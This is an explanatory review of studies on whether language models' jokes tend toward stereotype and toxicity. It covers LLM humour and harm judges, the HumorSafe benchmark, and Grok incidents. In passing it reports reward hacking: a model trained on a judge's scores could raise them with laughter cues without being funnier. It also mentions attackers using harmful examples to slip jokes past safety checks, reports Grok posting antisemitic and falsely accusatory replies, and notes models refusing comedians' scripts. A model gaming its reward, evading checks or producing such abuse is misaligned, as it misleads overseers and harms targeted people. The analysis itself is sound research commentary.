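Incongruity theory predicts that a good punchline defies expectation. Dogra and colleagues tested whether harmful punchlines do this with two measures from Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*. Both use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Strictly these are tokens, which may be parts of words. Let pᵢ(w) be the probability of word w at position i in a punchline of n words, given the setup and the punchline so far. The uncertainty, or entropy, of the punchline is

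U = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w)

where the inner sum runs over every word in the model's vocabulary. Its surprisal is

S = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the word that actually appears. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. Surprisal is high when the actual word was unlikely.

After "He kneaded the", a model might give "dough" a probability of 0.5, and "bread" and "money" 0.25 each. With natural logarithms, the entropy at this position is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 1.39, or about 1.04, whichever word comes next. The surprisal depends on the next word, and is 0.69 for "dough" and 1.39 for "money". The full measures average these values over the punchline.

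Dogra and colleagues expected harmful punchlines to be less probable, because safety training should discourage them. Entropy did rise with stereotypes, from 2.74 with none to 2.93 with strong ones. In natural logarithms, that is like choosing among 19 equally likely words instead of 15. Surprisal rose as expected for Llama and the two Mistral models, from 2.65 to 2.75, but fell from 2.83 to 2.76 for the OLMo family, which would mean that stereotyped punchlines were slightly more predictable than clean ones.

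Dogra and colleagues take that fall as a sign that stereotypes are part of what the models have learned about humour. But surprisal fell in only two of the three OLMo models. In the third, OLMo-2 13B, it was 2.65 without stereotypes and 2.66 with strong ones. The toxicity results don't fit the interpretation either, because severely toxic punchlines were more surprising than non-toxic ones in all six models. Mildly toxic punchlines were the most surprising, averaging 3.19, against 2.81 for severely toxic and 2.63 for non-toxic ones.

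It is also unclear what the measures capture. Dogra and colleagues sampled the jokes at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words, so a model's own punchlines should have lower surprisal than entropy. But in OLMo-2 7B's jokes without stereotypes, surprisal was 2.99 and entropy was 2.35. The most likely reason is that the probabilities were computed in a different context from the one in which the jokes were generated. According to their October 2025 preprint, they joined the setup to the punchline and computed the probabilities from that sequence. If they left out the instruction to make the joke funny, the figures measure how well a punchline continues the text in general, not how well it fits a request for a joke.

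Stereotypes might be predictable in any kind of writing, since a nurse in a serious story is also more likely to be a woman. To find out whether humour matters, researchers would have to ask the same models to continue the same setups seriously and compare the results. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that this control is missing and recommend it for future work. It would also help interpret the basic rates of harm, because a model that stereotyped in half of its serious continuations would have a bias that has little to do with jokes.

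Xie and colleagues did include serious text in their own study. They used GPT-2, an older model, to measure surprisal and entropy in 1,526 two-sentence jokes and as many non-jokes from the HaHackathon data. Jokes tended to score higher on both, but a classifier was right 56% of the time using surprisal alone, 57% using entropy alone and 58% using both, when guessing would give about 50%. The measures did beat earlier ones of the same type, as Xie and colleagues conclude, but they are poor predictors of whether a particular text is funny. A change of 0.1 in surprisal is therefore weak evidence about how stereotypes contribute to humour.

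### Satirical headlines and human laughter

Only one part of the study uses people's opinions of funniness, and its data come from *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Players of a game first edited headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* until they read like serious news. Horvitz and colleagues then gave the serious versions to language models and asked them to make the headlines satirical again. In one serious headline, the racing driver Jimmie Johnson was disqualified because an inspection found that his car broke the rules. In GPT-4's version, the inspection found a spaceship.

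Ten American students rated 100 headlines from each model, with three students per headline. Students who thought a headline was satire rated it as not funny, slightly humorous or funny, and the majority rating was used. Agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.33). Of GPT-4's headlines, 45% were rated at least "slightly humorous", but only 10% were rated "funny". The figures for real *Onion* headlines were 68% and 24%.

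Dogra and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to rate headlines by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct for harm. For all three models, stereotypes appeared in 14% to 18% of the satirical headlines and about 9% of the serious versions. This comes closest to the missing control because it compares funny and serious versions of the same material. The edits that made a headline satirical also seem to have added stereotypes in some cases, although most of the satire had none.

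They then compared the headlines that students had found funny with the rest. They report only percentages, but these fit groups of exactly 82 headlines for GPT-3.5, 94 for GPT-4 and 99 for Mistral-Instruct, so the counts can be worked out. The shares of "funny" headlines in these groups also show that a headline counted as funny if it met the lower threshold, "slightly humorous".

Across the three models, the judge found stereotypes in 25 of the 117 headlines that students found funny (21%) and in 21 of the 158 others (13%). A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if there were no real difference. Dogra and colleagues do not report these counts or the p-value, which are reconstructed from their published percentages. The test treats the headlines as independent, although the models worked from largely the same source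 headlines. The largest gap for a single model, GPT-4's, comes from only 13 stereotyped headlines, 8 among its 39 funny ones and 5 among its 55 others.

All three models show a difference in the same direction, so the satire data suggest a link between stereotypes and human amusement, but they are too few to establish one. Toxicity rates barely differ. By the same reconstruction, the judge called 99 of the 117 funny headlines toxic (85%) and 132 of the 158 others (84%).

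Even that comparison may be meaningless, because the judge also labelled about 82% of the serious headlines toxic. The judge in the main experiment labelled only 35% of the jokes toxic, and serious news headlines are unlikely to be more than twice as toxic as jokes built on setups from r/Jokes. The headline judge may have been reacting to subjects such as war and crime, but whatever the reason, a judge that labels so many serious headlines toxic can't show much about how much toxicity satire adds.

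### Does the stereotype cause the higher score?

Dogra and colleagues go further in the published paper than in the preprint, suggesting that the stereotype causes the higher scores. They argue that their comparison works like a matched-pair analysis because each setup has several punchlines, and they write that stereotyped punchlines consistently score higher than others for the same setup. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* cites their results as a hint that the humour that models learn may inherently contain unsafe content.

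Dogra and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring joke for each setup, then compared the average scores of the winners that had stereotypes with those of the winners that didn't. For any one model, those two groups come from different setups. Comparing punchlines with and without stereotypes for the same setup would be good evidence, since some setups are better than others.

Suppose one setup is about marriage and another about baking, and each has five punchlines. All the marriage punchlines contain a stereotype and score 0.9, while all the baking punchlines are clean and score 0.8. Among the winners, stereotyped punchlines score 0.1 higher than clean ones, but r/Jokes users may simply prefer jokes about marriage, since no stereotyped punchline beat a clean one on the same setup.

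A proper matched analysis would take each setup that produced both clean and stereotyped punchlines, subtract the average score of the clean ones from that of the stereotyped ones, and average the differences across setups. Dogra and colleagues have the data for this. If the average difference were positive, the quality of the setup couldn't explain it, though the punchlines might still differ in length, in detail or in how well they suit the forum's style. A stricter test would change only the stereotype. Horvitz and colleagues found that GPT-4 could remove the humour from a headline with a few edits, and a similar procedure might remove the stereotype from a punchline and leave the rest of the joke unchanged.

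Dogra and colleagues describe their findings as a "bias amplification loop", in which models write harmful jokes and scorers reward them. Selecting jokes by score would amplify harm only if the winners were more harmful than the jokes they beat. Dogra and colleagues did select the best of five jokes, but in their published results they compare the winners only with one another, not with the losers. Training could also amplify harm if a joke-writing model learned from the scores, but they did not train a model this way.

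## Can automatic judges tell what is funny and what is harmful?

Automatic judges predict only weakly which jokes people find funny. They recognise harm better, at least in English text. Any measured link between humour and harm depends on both kinds of judge, and edginess can mislead both. If the humour judge treats it as a sign of wit and the harm judge treats it as a sign of abuse, edgy jokes will score high on both scales even where readers see no connection.

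It doesn't take much shared error to produce a correlation. Let H be how funny readers find a joke, T how harmful they find it, and E how edgy its words and subject are. Suppose that the three are unrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that both instruments mistakenly add half of E:

humour score = H + 0.5E

harm score = T + 0.5E

The two scores have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a variance of 1.25 each, so their correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although the true correlation is zero. Dogra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.21 between humour and toxicity. A shared error of this size would be enough to produce a correlation about that large, though it may not be the reason for their result.

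Errors that the instruments don't share can hide a real link instead of creating a false one, because random noise in either score weakens the correlation.

### Predicting what people find funny

In an online version of the party game Cards Against Humanity, a player sees a sentence with a blank and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,947 of these rounds: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order. The models picked the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Always picking the card with the best record in other rounds, without reading the sentence, would have matched the player 19% of the time.

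Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. A model's low score may partly reflect how much people's tastes differ. But pairs of models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the player, so the models seem to have a common taste that people don't share.

Some of these preferences have little to do with the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. A simple statistical model using only each card's position and topic, and not the sentence, predicted 36% of Grok's choices but only 17% of GPT-5.2's.

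The topics of the chosen cards matter more for the link between humour and harm. Cards about bodily functions made up 31% to 40% of choices for every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% for the players. The same four models also chose more sexual cards than the players did. But all five avoided cards about identity, such as race or disability, even though they were told that it was fine to be politically incorrect. These cards made up 3% to 5% of the models' choices and 10% of the players'. Judges like these would overstate humour's link to crudeness and understate its link to jokes about groups. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the avoidance, but they did not test this.

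Cartoon captions let researchers compare models' judgements with a crowd's instead of one player's. Readers of *The New Yorker* rate thousands of captions for each cartoon in its weekly contest, which gives a full ranking. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, showed models one caption from the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, and asked which was funnier. The models picked the higher-ranked caption 52% to 69% of the time, and five experts averaged 78%. When one caption ranked in the 30s and the other in the low 300s, the models scored 51% to 58% and the experts 62%.

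The models made these comparisons using explanations of each caption written by OpenAI's o1-preview. An expert found that more than 85% of such explanations captured the humour. A judge can therefore have a good explanation of a joke and still fail to predict whether people will prefer it. Fine-tuning on 5,580 pairs from the same contest helped much more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy to 82% on the easier pairs and 63% on the closer ones.

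More recent results make the models look less bad, mainly because ordinary people do poorly too. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 was right on 69% of the easier pairs, compared with 55% for a group of 21 non-experts. An expert who was right every time on a set built from the contest's finalists was right on only 60% of the easier pairs and 40% of the closer ones. Editors and crowds want different things from a caption, so a judge that matches one may not match the other.

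A scorer fitted to one audience may also fail on another kind of joke. Larson trained a scorer on ratings from the caption contest, and it learned to rank new captions. But its scores for replies in a conversation correlated negatively with another model's predictions of laughter. Neither the scores nor the predictions measured human laughter, so it is unclear which were wrong.

### Calling most jokes funny

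If a judge gives nearly every joke a high score, its scores do little to show which jokes are better. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, found this pattern when models judged Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a topic. Four people rated each answer to 200 topics from 0 to 4, and three models rated the same answers.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
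|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes on the game's website | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Top answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

People gave the lowest score to answers taken from a different topic, which made no sense in their new context, but the models rated them almost as highly as the best answers. The models did recognise the serious answers, so they seem to detect whether something has the form of a joke but not whether it is funny. An offensive punchline that isn't funny could still earn a high humour score. GPT-4.1 also supplied the reward in the experiment with Qwen3-8B.

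Across all the answers, the models' funniness ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.17 to 0.27 with people's. GPT-4.1 also rated all three models' answers above the best human answers, while people rated them well below. Sakabe and colleagues also found that people's funniness ratings were most closely associated with how relatable an answer was, and the models' with how novel it was.

Asking a model to choose between two jokes works better than asking it to score each one. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, first had Llama 3.3 70B rate four components of each joke and combined the ratings into a total out of 100. Of about 12,000 totals, 88.5% were exactly 70. They then had it compare jokes in pairs and tested it against three people on 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 among the people and 0.43 with the model included, so the model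 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In Ajayi and Mitra's earlier work on HumorGen, the judge matched the human consensus on only 58% of 60 pairs, which is hard to tell from coin-flipping unless many of the pairs were ties.

Models may also favour their own jokes when judging. In a small trial on five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked their own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one. This is weak evidence of bias in GPT-5, because the Llama judge also picked GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time in the full contest. The Llama judge picked Gemini's jokes only 63% of the time, so bias seems more likely in Gemini's case.

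*Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) reviews findings that LLM judges favour longer texts and tend to accept whatever a question assumes. Asking a judge to rate how funny a joke is can therefore add to the problem, because the request assumes that the text is a joke.

### Recognising harm in a joke

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of harm detection in humour. It uses 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 images and about 1,200 videos, in English and Arabic, plus some videos that need no language. Seven people labelled every item as safe or harmful, and the majority decided. They also divided the harmful items into explicit ones, such as those with slurs or graphic images, and implicit ones, where the audience has to work out the harmful meaning.

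The table shows how often selected models labelled the written jokes correctly overall, and how much of the implicit and explicit harm they found.

| Model | English, overall | Implicit | Explicit | Arabic, overall | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 88% | 90% | 83% | 72% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 76% | 69% | 83% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 65% | 57% | 80% | 48% | 69% |
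| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 85% | 75% | 83% | 73% | 43% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| ALLaM 7B | 75% | 88% | 99% | 56% | 92% | 98% |

GPT-5.2 did well in English, where it detected implicit harm nearly as well as explicit harm. In Arabic it missed more than a quarter of the implicit harm, and DeepSeek-Reasoner missed more than half. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, found almost all the harm in Arabic, but only by flagging most jokes as harmful. Its overall accuracy implies that it flagged about three quarters of the safe Arabic jokes.

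Images were harder to judge. GPT-5.2 detected 89% of the explicit harm in English memes but only 50% of the implicit harm, and in Arabic memes it detected less than half of either kind. One open model, LLaVA-NeXT, detected no harm in any English meme but was still 62% accurate overall, because 62% of those memes were safe. Of the videos, 86% were harmful, so labelling every video harmful would have been 86% accurate. GPT-5 Pro, the most accurate model on the videos, reached 69%.

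Some of the models' errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. Sharshar and colleagues define harmful jokes in one place as those that use sensitive themes to demean or target someone, but their labelling guideline also covers sexual or violent themes that could merely cause discomfort. Under that guideline, a pun about a penis having its "ups and downs" counts as explicit harm. GPT-5.2 identified the innuendo but classified the joke as harmless on the grounds that it demeans nobody, and this was scored as a mistake. Jokes like this may be why both Gemini models detected a smaller share of the explicit harm in English than of the implicit harm.

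Other errors are more obvious. GPT-5.2 flagged "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes." as body-shaming because of the word "fat". It also treated a joke about crossing human and goat DNA as innocent wordplay, missing the suggestion of bestiality.

The seven raters agreed closely on the written jokes (Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87), which shows that they applied the guideline consistently. But all of them were native Arabic speakers and only two lived in North America, so other readers might judge the English jokes differently.

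LLM judges can also be too sensitive to who is joking about whom. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, a 2026 study, people and two LLM judges rated social sensitivity from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher when a privileged speaker's joke targeted a marginalised listener, by 0.58 points for people, 0.87 for a Llama judge and 1.11 for GPT-4o.

### Why toxicity classifiers misfire

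A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Swear words and the names of frequently targeted groups are common in abusive comments, so the classifier learns to treat them as signs of abuse. Suppose the word "gay" appears in 100 training comments, and 60 of them are abusive. A classifier that relies on the word will also tend to flag the other 40, such as a gay man's account of his wedding.

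Dialect can cause errors even earlier, when people label the comments. Friends who share a dialect may use a swear word or a reclaimed insult affectionately. A labeller who doesn't speak the dialect may mark it as abuse, and the classifier then learns the mistake.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of such errors on attempts to make language models less toxic using scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier. After the strongest measures, some texts still scored about 0.85 out of 1 on average, but people found almost none of them toxic. For one of the models, 30% of the high-scoring texts contained the word "gay".

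The measures also worsened the models' predictions of African-American English more than their predictions of English typical of white Americans. Welbl and colleagues did not measure the classifier's errors on each dialect, but a classifier that wrongly flagged harmless African-American English would produce this result.

These findings also matter for anyone who trains a model to be funny while using a classifier to penalise toxicity. Such training removes the toxic texts that the classifier catches, so its mistakes make up a larger share of what remains. A classifier that worked well on the original model's jokes may work poorly on the trained model's.

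Classifiers miss harm for a related reason. The joke "My aunt has just passed her driving test. The council is moving the lamp posts" relies on the reader to supply the belief that women can't drive. It contains no insult or hostile word, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary has nothing to detect.

Toxicity results can vary greatly depending on how much a rater relies on vocabulary. The classifiers flagged 71% of Dogra and colleagues' jokes as toxic, while the LLM judge flagged 35%.

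### One joke and three raters

A classifier that searches for keywords would probably flag the earlier joke, "My uncle says immigrants are lazy. He says it every day at noon, when he gets up," because "immigrants" and "lazy" occur together. If its list contained only slurs, it would pass the joke. Neither result would depend on the fact that the joke mocks the uncle.

A good LLM judge would probably recognise that the uncle is the butt of the joke. But if its only options are "no stereotype", "subtle" and "strong", it can't record that the joke ridicules the stereotype. It might well answer "subtle", since the stereotype is there. If it also rates the joke as funny, the joke counts as evidence that stereotypes and humour go together.

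Of ten human readers, perhaps seven would find the joke harmless, two would object to hearing the stereotype at all, and one would agree with the uncle. Welbl and colleagues found that sarcasm and quoted abuse often made toxicity hard for people to judge, even when the writer quoted the abuse to disagree with it. An average rating would hide both the disagreement among the ten readers and whether the two who objected were immigrants.

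A useful test is to change the second sentence so that the joke now supports the stereotype: "My uncle says immigrants are lazy. He hired one, and had to wake him for lunch." The keyword classifier would probably score both versions much the same. A judge that can't tell them apart is measuring a joke's topic, which is a poor proxy for harm.

### What a sound evaluation needs

People should rate both funniness and harm without knowing which model or method produced each joke. Ideally, separate panels would rate the two, so that someone's dislike of a joke's content can't lower their rating of its humour.

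The humour panel has to be larger. If r is the agreement between individual raters, the reliability of an average over k raters is roughly

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the HaHackathon data, agreement between raters was 0.124 for humour and 0.518 for offence. With three raters, the number used in many studies of jokes, their average score would have a reliability of about 0.30 for humour and 0.76 for offence. With twenty raters, the reliability for humour would rise to 0.74.

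The harm panel should include people from the groups the jokes are about, with their ratings reported separately. If they make up only 2% of the panel, even a strong reaction from all of them would barely change the average.

The evaluation also needs serious text on the same subjects, which Dogra and colleagues' main experiment lacked. This control can expose the shared error directly. If adding an insult to a serious sentence raises its humour score, the judge is scoring edginess as humour.

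Finally, the judge that chose the jokes shouldn't also evaluate them. When a judge picks the best of five jokes, it often picks one that it overrated, and scoring that joke again with the same judge repeats the mistake. Training on a judge's scores makes this worse, because the model can learn to raise its score without being funnier (reward hacking), for instance by adding laughter cues. Using a judge from another company only partly helps, because models from different companies share some preferences, so people should make the final evaluation.

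## What happens when newer models are asked to make text funnier?

Newer models usually produce harmless text when asked to rewrite a serious text as a funny one. In HumorSafe, a July 2026 benchmark, about 11% of rewrites of new texts were toxic, most only mildly, even though the prompt included an example of a harmful joke. Cui, Yue and colleagues present the benchmark in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*. It prompts models for humour without training them or selecting outputs by humour score.

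To build the benchmark, Cui and colleagues made serious versions of jokes by removing the humour while keeping the meaning. They then gave a model one pair, with the serious version first and the joke second, as an example of how to make a text funny. The example marked which text was humorous but contained no indication that the joke might be harmful.

In a mild pair of this kind, "An accountant opened a bakery" might become "An accountant opened a bakery, and every loaf is plain." If the next text is "A librarian joined a gym," the model has to infer what made the first rewrite funny, and it could reasonably infer that it was mocking people's jobs.

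The models were asked to make text funnier under two conditions, each with 375 texts. In one, they rewrote a new text. In the other, they rewrote the serious text from the example in the prompt. The original joke was also in the prompt, so a model could simply copy it. As a baseline, the models also continued existing jokes, much as in Dogra and colleagues' experiments.

The five models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-Flash, several of which are the cheaper versions in their families. One LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated humour, and another, GPT-5.1, rated stereotypes and toxicity. Human experts then reviewed the ratings and decided the final labels by majority vote. Using two judges improves on Dogra and colleagues' design, in which a single judge rated both humour and harm. But the experts could see the LLM ratings, which may have swayed their own.

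The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published results for each.

| Label | Continuing a joke | Rewriting a new text | Restoring the original joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly toxic | 6.1% | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Severely toxic | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Subtle stereotype | 4.0% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Strong stereotype | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Hilarious | 3.0% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that both toxicity and stereotypes are significantly more common when models rewrite text than when they continue a joke. That holds for toxicity, and for stereotypes when the models restored the original jokes. For new texts, however, strong stereotypes became slightly more common and subtle ones slightly less so, and the total rose only from 4.9% to 5.0%.

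Mild toxicity in new texts also rose for only three of the models, from 7% to 13% for DeepSeek, from 3% to 9% for GPT-OSS and from 3% to 10% for Qwen. It stayed at about 10% for Kimi and just under 8% for GPT-5-mini.

Severe toxicity was about seven times as common in restored jokes as in the baseline of continued jokes, but very few baseline jokes were severely toxic. One text in 375 is 0.27%, so the percentages imply six such jokes in the baseline (three from DeepSeek, one each from Kimi, GPT-OSS and Qwen, and none from GPT-5-mini), compared with about 41 restored jokes. The increase is too large to be a fluke, but three more severely toxic jokes in the baseline would have cut the multiple from about seven to less than five.

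### Was it the humour or the example?

Cui and colleagues took the example pairs from jokes they had chosen because they were harmful. That choice makes sense for testing whether models pick up harmful ways of being funny, but it means the benchmark measures imitation as well as humour. A model that writes a cruel joke after reading one may be copying its cruelty, and might have written something gentle if the example had been a pun.

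Repeating the test with a harmless joke as the example, and again with no example, would separate these explanations. If toxicity stayed near 11% in both conditions, the request for humour would be responsible. If it fell to the level of ordinary rewriting, the original example would be responsible.

The texts also differ between conditions. The restored jokes came from the dataset by Horvitz and colleagues, whose work on satirical headlines is discussed above. The new texts came from Chumor 2.0, a collection of jokes from the Chinese forum Ruo Zhi Ba, after Cui and colleagues had removed the humour in the same way. They don't specify which texts the baseline used. Part of the gap between continuing a joke and rewriting a text could therefore come from the texts themselves, since headlines and riddles suit different kinds of jokes.

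The serious versions may also not have been very serious, because about 63% of them still counted as amusing. The removal may have left some humour behind, or the humour judge may have been as lenient as the models that Sakabe and colleagues tested on Oogiri. In all three conditions, more than 90% of the models' texts were labelled Amusing, so the labels barely separate good jokes from poor ones. With that caveat, the share of Hilarious texts was highest in the baseline, the least toxic condition, which is the opposite of what one would expect if harm made these models' jokes funnier.

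The imitation result still matters in practice because a comedian who wants help with a routine may well paste in their own material to show the model the style. If that material is nasty, it gives the model the same kind of example as the benchmark does. Cui and colleagues also show that attackers could exploit this tendency to get harmful jokes past safety checks.

### Are newer models safer than the older ones?

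When the HumorSafe models continued jokes, the toxicity rate was 6.5% and the stereotype rate was 4.9%. Both are far below the rates for the small open models that Dogra and colleagues tested in 2025, where the LLM judge found toxicity in 35% of the jokes and stereotypes in 58%. Several things besides the models changed between the two studies, so the lower rates alone are not enough to conclude that models became much safer in a year.

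One difference is that Dogra and colleagues chose setups to leave room for a stereotype, while Cui and colleagues report no such selection for their baseline.

The judge probably matters even more. Both studies measured toxicity in satire that models wrote from Horvitz and colleagues' serious texts. Dogra and colleagues' judge labelled about 84% of the satirical headlines toxic, and almost as many of the serious ones. GPT-5.1 and the human reviewers labelled only 14% of the restored jokes in HumorSafe toxic. Different models wrote the two sets, and the samples of headlines may differ too, but a judge that flags so many serious headlines must account for much of the gap.

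The models themselves may well have improved, since they are newer, some are much larger, and their developers have had more time to train them against abusive output. Estimating that improvement would take two simple steps. Having GPT-5.1 rate the 2025 jokes would show how much of the gap is due to the judge, and then having the newer models complete the 2025 setups would show how much is due to the models.

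Even after a harmful example, nearly 90% of the new rewrites were free of toxicity and about 95% were free of stereotypes, by the judges' standards. For now, these results count against the view that a model can't be funny without being offensive. However, few of the rewrites were rated Hilarious, so they may not have been very funny.

### What AI agents post and what comedians ask for

Cui and colleagues also studied humour that no experimenter had requested, using posts from Moltbook, a social network where the accounts belong to AI agents (programs that use a language model to act with little supervision). Earlier researchers had sorted more than 30,000 entries from before February 2026 by topic and into five levels of toxicity. Cui and colleagues then labelled each entry as humorous or not.

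Humorous entries were more likely to be unsafe than serious ones, especially at the levels called Edgy and Manipulative. They made up more than half of the entries at the Edgy level and more than half of the unsafe content in several subject areas, including politics, identity and socialising.

This fits the claim that harm and humour go together, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The humour label records whether an entry is a joke, not how funny it is, so it can't show whether funnier jokes were more harmful. "Edgy" also comes close to describing a comic style, so the toxicity and humour labels may share an error.

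Cui and colleagues also note that more than 20% of entries were humorous even at the highest toxicity levels. That figure means little without the share of humorous entries across the whole site. If that share were also about 20%, humour would be no more common among the most toxic entries than elsewhere.

The data also don't show why an agent posted what it did. An owner who instructs an agent to be a provocateur will probably get both jokes and insults from it, so the two would occur together even if joking had no effect on harm. Comparing humorous and serious posts by the same agent would address much of this problem.

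Cui and colleagues surveyed 45 stand-up comedians who performed at a theatre with both Chinese and English comedy. They were aged 20 to 59 and ranged from beginners to performers with more than 300 shows. Of the 45, 71% used language models to refine and review scripts, 47% used them to find ideas, and 64% planned to use them more. The benchmark's focus on rewriting therefore matches what these performers do, although a survey of one comedy community may not represent the profession.

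Of the 35 people who used AI, 11 (31%) had run into refusals on safety grounds, 26% occasionally and 6% often. Cui and colleagues suggest that comedians may find it hard to recognise unsafe material and may therefore submit it without enough scrutiny. But a refusal doesn't establish that the material was unsafe, because a cautious model might refuse to polish a joke about a funeral that the comedian already knows is dark. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the refused jokes, which the survey didn't collect.

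### Funnier pictures

Asking for humour can also change who appears in a picture. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni got the idea for the experiment in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025) while using ChatGPT. When they asked for a funnier version of a picture of a white man driving a car, the new driver was obese and wore oversized glasses.

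Two research assistants, who didn't know what the study was testing, entered 150 prompts describing people doing everyday things. They then asked for each image to be made funnier and repeated the process, which gave 600 images. The researchers coded the people in them for race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment.

In the funnier images, stereotyped depictions of older people, heavy people and people with poor eyesight became more common, while women and racial minorities appeared less often. Saumure and colleagues had expected the reverse, because earlier research suggested that humour would bring out racial and gender bias. Saumure's explanation is that developers have worked hardest to prevent bias against politically sensitive groups, leaving other groups as the butt of the joke.

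The models that played Cards Against Humanity showed a similar pattern, avoiding identity and mostly favouring bodily functions. In both experiments, asking for humour seems to have pushed the output towards subjects that safety training covers less thoroughly, though neither tested this.

Some of the change in the pictures may reflect the makeup of the original images. None of the first 150 showed anyone with a high body weight, so that group could only become more common. Women appeared in about 10% of them, so their share could have risen or fallen. PsyPost quotes Saumure as giving national averages of 73.6% for women and 50.5% for people of high body weight, but the two figures are presumably swapped.

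The experiment also needs a comparison with another request, such as making each image more dramatic, because any instruction to exaggerate might produce bigger bodies and thicker glasses. The finding applies only partly to language models, since the bias appeared to come mainly from DALL-E, a separate image generator that drew each picture from a description written by ChatGPT.

Still, the pictures show a kind of harm that joke ratings could easily miss. To notice that women have disappeared from the set, someone has to count who appears across many images, because rating the toxicity of a single image won't show it. The same would be true of a collection of jokes.

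### Grok's instructions in July 2025

In one case outside experiments, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025, and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of this came without prompting from users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI blamed an update that had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. The company said that it had run experiments to find which lines were responsible, and named three:

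- Grok should be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases to make replies more engaging, and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed, including hate speech. Matching a user's tone can be harmless, but in an abusive thread it means writing more abuse.

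Another of the added lines allowed Grok to make jokes "when appropriate". *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, shows that this line was not among the three the company blamed. xAI instead attributes the posts to permission to offend, the copying of users' tone and the pursuit of engagement. If xAI is right, the incident is poor evidence that asking for humour makes a model hateful.

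That account comes from xAI, the company responsible, which published its conclusion but not the results of its experiments. An outside expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. xAI maintained that the update was independent of the underlying model.

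xAI had also made a separate change to Grok's public instructions a few days earlier. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* reports that xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Two sets of instructions changed within days of each other, and the training may have changed too, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to tell which change was responsible. None of the instructions that seem most likely to have mattered was a request to be funny.

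### Roasts on request

In 2026, people began using Grok to produce abuse presented as comedy. A roast is a comic routine that insults someone who is usually present and has agreed to it, but the targets on X had not agreed.

In March, users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs and fatal disasters. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. When a user asked for a post about Rangers and told Grok not to hold back, it blamed the club for the 1971 Ibrox disaster. Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X.

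A user asked Grok for a vulgar roast of the footballer Diogo Jota, in a prompt that called him a "brother killer". Jota had died in a car crash alongside his brother, and Grok's reply accused him of murder (Reason, 2026). The false accusation was already in the prompt, so even a model that is very bad at humour could have repeated it.

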